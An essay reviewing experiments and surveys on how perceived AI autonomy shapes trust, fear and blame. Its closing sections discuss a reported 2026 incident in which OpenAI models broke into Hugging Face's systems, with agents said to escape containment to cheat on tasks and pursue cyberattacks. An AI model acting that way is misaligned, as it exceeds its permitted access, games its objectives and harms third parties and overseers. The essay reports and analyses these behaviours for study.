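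Although the crash was clearly the other driver's fault, people blamed the nameless self-driving car and its makers more than the ordinary car and its makers (d = 1.29). This is unsurprising because people with the ordinary car were driving it themselves. They blamed Iris less than the nameless car (d = 0.44), which Waytz and colleagues attribute to Iris seeming to have a more human-like mind. However, Iris also announced what was about to happen, which is itself a sign of competence, so the name and gender may have mattered less than Waytz and colleagues suggest.

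Describing a robot as autonomous made people see more of a threat to human safety, resources, identity and uniqueness, and increased their support for halting robotics research. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites this finding, which apparently comes from a 2017 paper by Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck.

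*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies. In the first, 242 people read that either a human driver or a computer program would make life-and-death decisions in a new car. They rated this as less acceptable for the program (2.80 on a five-point scale) than for the human (4.33), a very large difference (d = 1.60). The study compared a machine with a person, so it doesn't isolate the effect of agency.

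In their later studies, people still objected when they knew that the machine's decision had turned out well, but objected less if the machine only advised and a human made the final decision. Making the machine seem more expert also reduced objections if its advantage was obvious, but making it seem more able to feel did not. People objected partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. They therefore seem to want a machine's authority to match how well they believe it can think and feel.

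### An assistant that sets its own goals

Pauketat and colleagues varied autonomy and feeling separately in four experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant that did calculations, solved problems, and searched for and summarised information. In the first experiment, half of the 254 participants read that Corion could switch itself on at any time and had recently stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. The others read that it stayed off until somebody switched it on.

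Describing Corion as autonomous made people slightly more likely to think that AI in general could be harmful (d = 0.28), but it didn't increase their support for bans on advanced AI. It had a much larger effect on how much of a mind they thought Corion had (d = 1.47). They also thought Corion was more capable of feeling (d = 1.30), although the description of its autonomy didn't mention feelings. And they thought AI systems deserved somewhat better treatment (d = 0.44).

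The second experiment described Corion as either able or unable to feel. The ability to feel also increased perceived harm (d = 0.32). The third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 participants, specified both whether Corion was autonomous and whether it could feel. The ability to feel then had no significant effect on perceived harm. Autonomy still increased perceived harm, but explained only about 1% of the variation in the third experiment and 0.3% in the fourth.

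A plausible explanation is that people who read only that Corion has feelings assume it also acts for itself, and worry about that rather than about its feelings. In the second experiment, describing Corion as having feelings made it seem much more autonomous (d = 1.64). Pauketat and colleagues found some support for this explanation in an exploratory analysis, but they also note that news about AI had changed between the experiments.

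These effects on fear are small, and participants read only a few paragraphs about an imaginary product. In the fourth experiment, 114 people who read about a Corion with neither autonomy nor feeling failed the attention check, compared with 9 to 22 in each of the other groups. The researchers excluded everyone who failed, so the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable.

### Does initiative make a system seem more intelligent?

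The two versions of Corion could do the same work, so the difference in perceived mind suggests that people infer mental ability from initiative. But the scale averaged answers about thinking analytically with answers about having feelings, so the published average doesn't show how much of the increase was in perceived intelligence. The driving experiment also averaged "how smart" the car seemed with how well it could sense, anticipate and plan, and a car that steers itself really can do more than one that doesn't.

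*The New Social Image* (2026), a study of AI at work, distinguishes reactive systems, which wait for a request, from proactive ones, which act before anyone asks. It cites an earlier finding that people prefer more proactive personas because they seem more energetic and upbeat. This suggests that proactivity makes an assistant more likeable, but not necessarily that it makes the assistant seem more intelligent.

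A cleaner test would use two assistants that had both noticed two overlapping appointments in a user's calendar. One would mention the overlap unprompted and the other only when the user asked. Participants would have to know that both had noticed it, because otherwise they might think the first assistant was better at spotting problems. If they still rated the first assistant as more intelligent, they would be responding to its initiative alone.

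### Trusting advice and trusting actions

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people's impressions of a language model's mind predict how they use its advice. In the summer of 2024, 410 US adults rated ChatGPT on 20 mental capacities. They also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing what they believed was ChatGPT's choice. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time.

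When ChatGPT's advice conflicted with their own answer, people switched 58% of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent switched considerably more often, while those who thought it more capable of feeling switched slightly less often. People who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't take its advice more often (−0.10). So how much people say they trust an AI system can be a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

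Colombatto and colleagues measured these impressions without varying them, so the experiment can't show that perceived intelligence causes trust. People who already relied on ChatGPT may have given it higher ratings. The intelligence ratings also included planning and deciding, so the results don't separate trust in a capable agent from trust in a knowledgeable predictor.

An agent system needs a further kind of trust. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, points out that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, its user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether the result is correct. The paper borrows an older distinction between trust in someone's ability and trust in their integrity. If an agent sent a client an excellent reply before its user had decided whether to take the job, the user might trust its writing more but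 its behaviour less.

### Who gets the blame when an agent does harm?

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado asked people in the UK and US about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one of their five studies, they gave about 160 people different versions of the story. In the low-agency version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking banks. In the medium version, the user asked it only to make money, and it chose hacking. In the high-agency version, the AI also chose the goal, after inferring that money would give it more influence. Participants rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

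| AI's agency | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: user sets goal and means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium: AI chooses the means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High: AI chooses goal and means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the user less and the AI more when the AI chose the means, but letting it choose the goal as well made almost no difference. They apparently held the AI responsible without requiring it to have goals of its own, which Jaeger thinks are necessary for real agency.

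Part of the shift probably occurs because the user orders a crime in the low-agency version but makes a harmless request in the medium one. Another study reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks. Participants gave the person a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice, so people do blame machines for their choices, but less than they blame other people.

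Carro and Lagnado added a company that had developed the AI and had either ignored the results of its security tests or failed to run them. Participants gave this developer high ratings as a cause. Including it lowered the user's ratings, especially in the medium-agency story, but hardly changed the AI's.

Their last study described the AI as a language model that interpreted the request and an agentic tool that carried it out. In the medium-agency story, people blamed the tool more (79) than the language model (70), although the language model had planned the steps. Blame for the user fell to 28, from 50 when the AI was described as a single system. Describing an agent's architecture may therefore change who people hold responsible, even if the behavior is the same.

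All five studies asked people for their opinions about fictional hacking stories. A court, or a manager whose own AI agent had just lost a client's money, might judge differently.

### Why the same cue can reassure or frighten

The findings about trust and fear conflict less than they seem to, partly because the experiments measured different things. The drivers rated how well one car would do its job, whereas Corion's readers rated whether AI in general might do harm. Someone could trust a car to drive them to work and still worry about what AI will do to future generations.

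The machines also had different kinds of autonomy. The self-driving car steered and changed speed on a given road after a person turned these features on with a button, while Corion could turn itself on and abandon its work for something that interested it more. A competent machine is more useful when it can choose how to do its task. If it can choose its own goal, its owner has reason to worry however competent it is, because it might use that competence for something else.

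The amount of harm a system can do probably also affects how much moral agency people attribute to it. Ladak and colleagues' survey measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for each system to harm a person and how responsible the system would be for a bad outcome. Cicero scored highest on agency but fairly low on moral agency. Tesla's self-driving car scored highest on moral agency (55), about level with a chimpanzee. People may take a car's choices more seriously because a car can kill someone, while Cicero can only betray other players in a board game.

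This account predicts that autonomy will increase trust most when a machine is skilled, its user can stop it and its mistakes do little harm. It predicts that autonomy will increase fear most when the machine can choose its own goals and its mistakes are irreversible. The experiments fit this pattern, but they differ from one another in too many ways to test it. Researchers could test it by varying whether the same agent has a good or bad record, whether it has a stop button, and whether it is asked to book a restaurant or an operation.

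### Managing agency without adding a personality

A machine's appearance and behaviour seem to affect different impressions of its mind. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* cites one study in which a human-like appearance made robots seem more capable of experience, and another in which behaviour affected their perceived agency. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* adds that agency rarely conflicts with people's idea of a machine, because they expect machines to calculate, plan and carry out tasks, whereas they regard feeling as distinctively human.

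Wording often affects both whether an AI seems to act by itself and whether it seems to have human-like abilities. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) edited descriptions of AI in two ways. It changed "the model performs a task" to "the model is used to perform a task", which removes the suggestion that the model acts by itself, and "thinks about the problem" to "processes the problem", which removes a human-like ability. Many passages received both edits, so any effect on readers could come from either.

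Designers can adjust an AI system's agency and its human likeness separately. A coding agent needs some freedom to choose its steps, but it doesn't need a name, a voice or apparent moods. Pauketat and colleagues suggest adjusting how often a chatbot uses personal pronouns and other human conventions, and letting people set how much autonomy an AI teammate has. Removing pronouns would make an agent seem less human without limiting what it can do, so a careless user might supervise it too little.

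Limits on action are more useful because they change both the risk and people's impression of the system. An agent could show its plan before it starts and ask for approval before sending an email or deleting a file. Bigman and Gray's finding about advisers suggests that people would accept such a system more readily in life-and-death decisions.

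## Public opinion and the argument over how to describe AI agents

Surveys show what large numbers of people would let AI do in their own lives, although they can't vary how a machine behaves, as experiments can. In surveys from 2026, people in the United States, Britain and Australia mostly preferred AI that helps or waits for approval to AI that acts by itself. The surveys show less about whether people think AI has intentions. People argued publicly about whether it does that autumn, after OpenAI models broke into another company's systems.

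### What people think of when they hear "AI"

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked a representative sample of 5,119 US adults for "the first type of artificial intelligence" that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%). Fewer than 1% mentioned AI agents, and fewer than 1% mentioned driverless cars. When US adults answer general questions about "AI", they are therefore probably thinking more about chatbots than about systems that take actions.

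This makes some well-known results harder to interpret. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults held that view in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people from 24 to 28 September 2026. The poll used a probability-based panel, which recruits people at random, and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Some of them may fear an AI that escapes its owners, while others may not want a program to decide who gets a loan.

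### What people would let an agent do

*Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) describes a survey of 1,442 Australian adults that the market research firm Conjointly ran in October 2026. Only 26% would consider using a personal AI agent, 51% would not and 23% were unsure. Half would not let an agent do any of ten common activities without checking with them first. The most accepted activity was adding items to a shopping list, which 25% would allow. A wrong item on a shopping list does almost no harm, so many people's reluctance seems to involve more than fear of harmful mistakes. They may just see no need for an agent.

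Cawley (2026), in *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI*, covers a survey of 2,000 UK adults by another pollster, Censuswide. InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same survey, gives the figures behind its headline, which translates as "84% of Britons are not ready to give AI agents significant control". The 84% consists of three groups:

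- 34% would give agents no control over their lives.
- 27% would prefer AI to prepare an action and wait for a person's approval.
- 23% would let it do routine tasks but wanted to approve more important steps.

Half of the respondents therefore accepted some kind of agent as long as they could approve the important steps. Answers differed widely by age. Among people aged 55 and over, 47% would give agents no control, while 20% of those aged 25 to 34 would be comfortable giving them a high level.

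British answers also seem to depend on the question. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports a survey by the pollster Attest in which three-quarters were willing to hand AI some financial tasks, but few would let it move their savings or trade investments. "Control over your life" sounds more alarming than "financial tasks", which may include only low-risk work such as sorting receipts.

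Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* more directly compares letting AI advise with letting it decide. Researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults online in July 2026. The sample was not random, so they used quotas and weights to match the population. Fewer than one in ten people would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. More would let AI assist without making the final decision, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. But 45% to 54% wanted no AI involvement, depending on the decision. Keeping a human in charge would therefore satisfy some of the people who object to AI decisions, but apparently not most of them.

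Many people use AI despite this wariness. In the same survey, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 48% of daily users said they were worried about the technology.

### Does the public divide AI into answering and acting?

YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April. It found that 47% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to provide accurate information, and 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions. The two questions differ in subject as well as in whether AI answers or decides, so the gap doesn't by itself show a preference for AI that answers. Someone could distrust AI's ethical advice just as much as its ethical decisions.

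YouGov also asked how capable AI is now compared with people who do each task professionally. Each person rated a random 15 of 22 tasks, including these:

| Task | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 19% |
| Creating software | 34% | 24% |
| Predicting weather patterns | 33% | 22% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 54% |
| Writing novels | 13% | 51% |
| Running a business | 12% | 52% |
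| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 58% |

People rated AI poorly at driving and running a business, which involve a lot of action, and just as poorly at writing novels. They rated it fairly well at creating software, which AI now often does as an agent. A simple explanation is that people doubt AI at tasks that seem to require judgement, taste or responsibility for others. They don't seem to think AI is good at answering and bad at acting.

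### How much harm do people expect from agents?

According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it; 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents. Because people had to choose between the two, someone who chose humans might still be very worried about agents.

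The poll also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, although there had been several widely reported incidents with AI agents in between. Those incidents don't seem to have changed what most people expected from AI in their own lives, though they may have changed views on other things, such as the risk to humanity.

### Why these surveys can't establish the effect of perceived agency

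None of these results shows that seeing AI as an agent causes people to distrust it, because the surveys record attitudes without varying how much agency people perceive. Someone who opposes giving AI the final say on parole may think that it has goals of its own, that it is biased, or that a prisoner deserves to hear the decision from a human, and would give the same survey answer in each case.

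Attitudes can also change for reasons unrelated to what AI does. Rutgers reports that the share of Democrats who had confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%. Both groups could use the same AI products, and overall confidence stayed at 46%. Politics is a much more likely cause than a change in how much agency people saw in AI. The experiments with cars and fictional assistants are better evidence about causes because they randomly varied the machine or its description, but they tested far fewer situations.

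### The metaphors people choose for AI

A survey question about "autonomous AI agents" already describes AI as something that acts. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues avoided this by asking people to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers from US adults between May 2023 and August 2024, with a new online sample of about 1,000 people in each of 12 months. The samples matched the population on gender, ethnicity, education and age.

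Software and manual sorting produced 20 groups of metaphors for AI. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Fewer people chose a child (4%), a teacher (3%), a friend (2%), a god (1%) or a thief (57 people, or 0.5%).

Cheng and colleagues then used a language model to score how human-like each metaphor was by estimating whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For example, "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. People compared AI more often to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine.

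The researchers also scored warmth and competence by comparing the wording of each metaphor with lists of words for each quality and its opposite. Warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. The scores are crude for single answers. For example, "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" scored as warm, while "Like an imaginary friend" scored as cold. Averaging thousands of answers removes some of this error, but a change in people's vocabulary could still look like a change in their feelings.

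People who chose metaphors that made AI seem warmer and more competent tended to trust AI more and be more willing to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. For willingness to use AI, the figure rose from 10% to 18%. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. Human-likeness was a weaker predictor. Women and non-binary people chose more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, so people who see AI as more human-like don't reliably trust it more.

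Cheng and colleagues say that their data can't establish causes. A friendly metaphor might make people trust AI, but people who already find a chatbot useful might start calling it a friend. Participants all gave their metaphor before rating their trust, so writing that AI is a thief may have lowered some ratings.

The human-likeness score also doesn't measure perceived agency. One participant compared AI to a tame wolf, an animal that pursues goals even though the pronoun "it" suits it. The growth in human-like metaphors therefore doesn't show that more people came to believe AI has intentions.

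### Did OpenAI's models "go rogue"?

In mid-2026, OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Many people saw this as an AI "going rogue", and Quinnipiac began the press release about its September poll by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

The word "rogue" may be misleading because it suggests that a system served its owners and then turned against them. Bengio describes agents in the incidents of those months as escaping their containment to cheat on tasks people had assigned them, which suggests they broke the rules while still trying to succeed at those tasks. But he also says that agents coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks, and "rogue" at least conveys that nobody asked for this.

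In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, a 2026 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Archer and Nobel Suhendra argue that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself. A rogue AI is supposed to be generally intelligent, yet so literal-minded that it would do anything to carry out a harmless request. They think general intelligence includes the ability to reconsider a plan when it stops making sense. A system that can't do this isn't fully general, so they see the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of AI's limited generality, not a rebellion.

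Some writers call language models "plot extenders" because, in their view, a model continues whatever story its context has begun but can't notice when the story has become absurd. They think giving a model a body, tools or the ability to learn from outcomes wouldn't by itself change this. They also think people become responsible for their plans by questioning them and making them their own, and that a language model can't do this.

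This is close to Jaeger's view that real intelligence requires goals of one's own, and it has a similar weakness. People can reflect on what they are doing, understand it fully and still do harm, as a fraudster may when he thinks a scheme through and decides it is worth the risk. A general intelligence that questioned its plans might likewise choose a dangerous one, so there is no contradiction in fearing it. A system with excellent hacking skills and poor judgement would also be dangerous without being fully general, and Archer and Suhendra accept that present systems pose risks.

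Their account could be tested against Bengio's, which attributes such behaviour largely to training that rewards success. Researchers could give an agent a hard task whose score it could raise by breaking into another computer. In one version, the instructions would read like a hacker thriller, and in another like a tax manual. Both accounts could be partly true, but if the agent is mainly extending a plot, the style should make a big difference. If training has taught it to do whatever succeeds, it should matter more whether breaking in raises the score.

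### Written culture with a harness

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi offer another way to describe agents without treating them as people. They compare AI to the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander the Great's conquests, as Farrell explains in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (2026). The singers of such epics learned the standard characters, phrases and situations, and used them to compose a new version at each performance instead of memorising thousands of lines. Similarly, a language model has learned the patterns of an enormous body of writing, which includes much practical knowledge as well as stories.

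Farrell draws on the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living individual, and intellect, which is the stored and shared product of many people's intelligence. On this view, a language model contains intellect but isn't becoming an individual intelligence. It becomes an agent when a harness, or scaffold, runs its text as commands and returns the results, which the model adds to the story it is writing. Farrell thinks this explains how agents find mathematical proofs and break into computers, since in both cases they get feedback from software on which attempts worked.

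This describes well how a model and its harness work together, without treating the model as either a person or a parrot. It explains the break-in less well, because feedback accounts for why an agent abandons a method of attack that fails, but not why it was attacking at all. Barzun's distinction also excludes stored knowledge from intelligence by definition. But many people would call a system intelligent if it could use that knowledge to prove a theorem that no person could prove, even if every idea in the proof came from people.

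The comparison with myth could also make it harder to see who is responsible for an AI model. Nobody in particular wrote the *Iliad*, but a company decides which texts to train a model on, how to train it and when to release it.

### Who is responsible when nobody specified the behaviour?

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* argues that describing AI systems as independent agents diverts attention from the organisations that build, buy and use them for their own purposes. It attributes random variation in a system's output to randomness its developers built in, and unexpected behaviour to complexity or error. The paper favours "automated" over "autonomous" as a description of self-driving cars. It also argues that an AI system can't lie, because lying requires knowing the truth, so complaints about false statements should go to the company that operates the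 system.

The worry about responsibility is reasonable, because a company whose product has just broken into someone else's systems could deflect blame by saying that "an AI went rogue." People who read Carro and Lagnado's fictional stories blamed the user less when the AI chose by itself to hack banks, but this doesn't show how much the word "rogue" affected anyone's view of OpenAI. Quinnipiac's poll gives little sign that such language had won the companies much sympathy by September, since 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But the poll can't show how people would have answered if they had never heard of rogue agents.

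Calling an AI agent a tool may shift responsibility from its developer to its user, since we usually blame a person who hits their thumb with a hammer, not the manufacturer. According to InternetUA, the lawyer Jonathan Armstrong thinks users will usually be responsible for what their AI does, even if the result surprises them. That may be fair when a user gives careless instructions, but it seems less fair when a user asks for something harmless and the agent breaks into a computer because of how its developer trained it.

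Calling the behaviour an error can also hide a pattern. An ordinary software fault usually makes a program worse at its task, but an agent that repeatedly finds ways to cheat is behaving more systematically. A company that looks only for malfunctions may not notice that its agent has become very good at cheating.

The best reason for Bengio's "as if" language is that it helps people predict what an agent will do next without technical jargon. Saying that an agent behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded is enough for that purpose. Bengio adds that these words aren't meant to absolve developers of accountability, because the behaviour results from the path companies have chosen and could change with better governance and a different kind of training. Readers may forget this caveat, though, and headlines are too short to include it.

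Describing a system as an agent needn't excuse the people responsible for it. People say that a dog decided to bite the postman, and they still expect its owner to pay for the damage. They would also want to know whether the owner had trained it to attack and who had left the gate open. Similarly, a good account of the Hugging Face break-in would explain what task the models had, what their training had rewarded, who was running them and which safeguards had failed.
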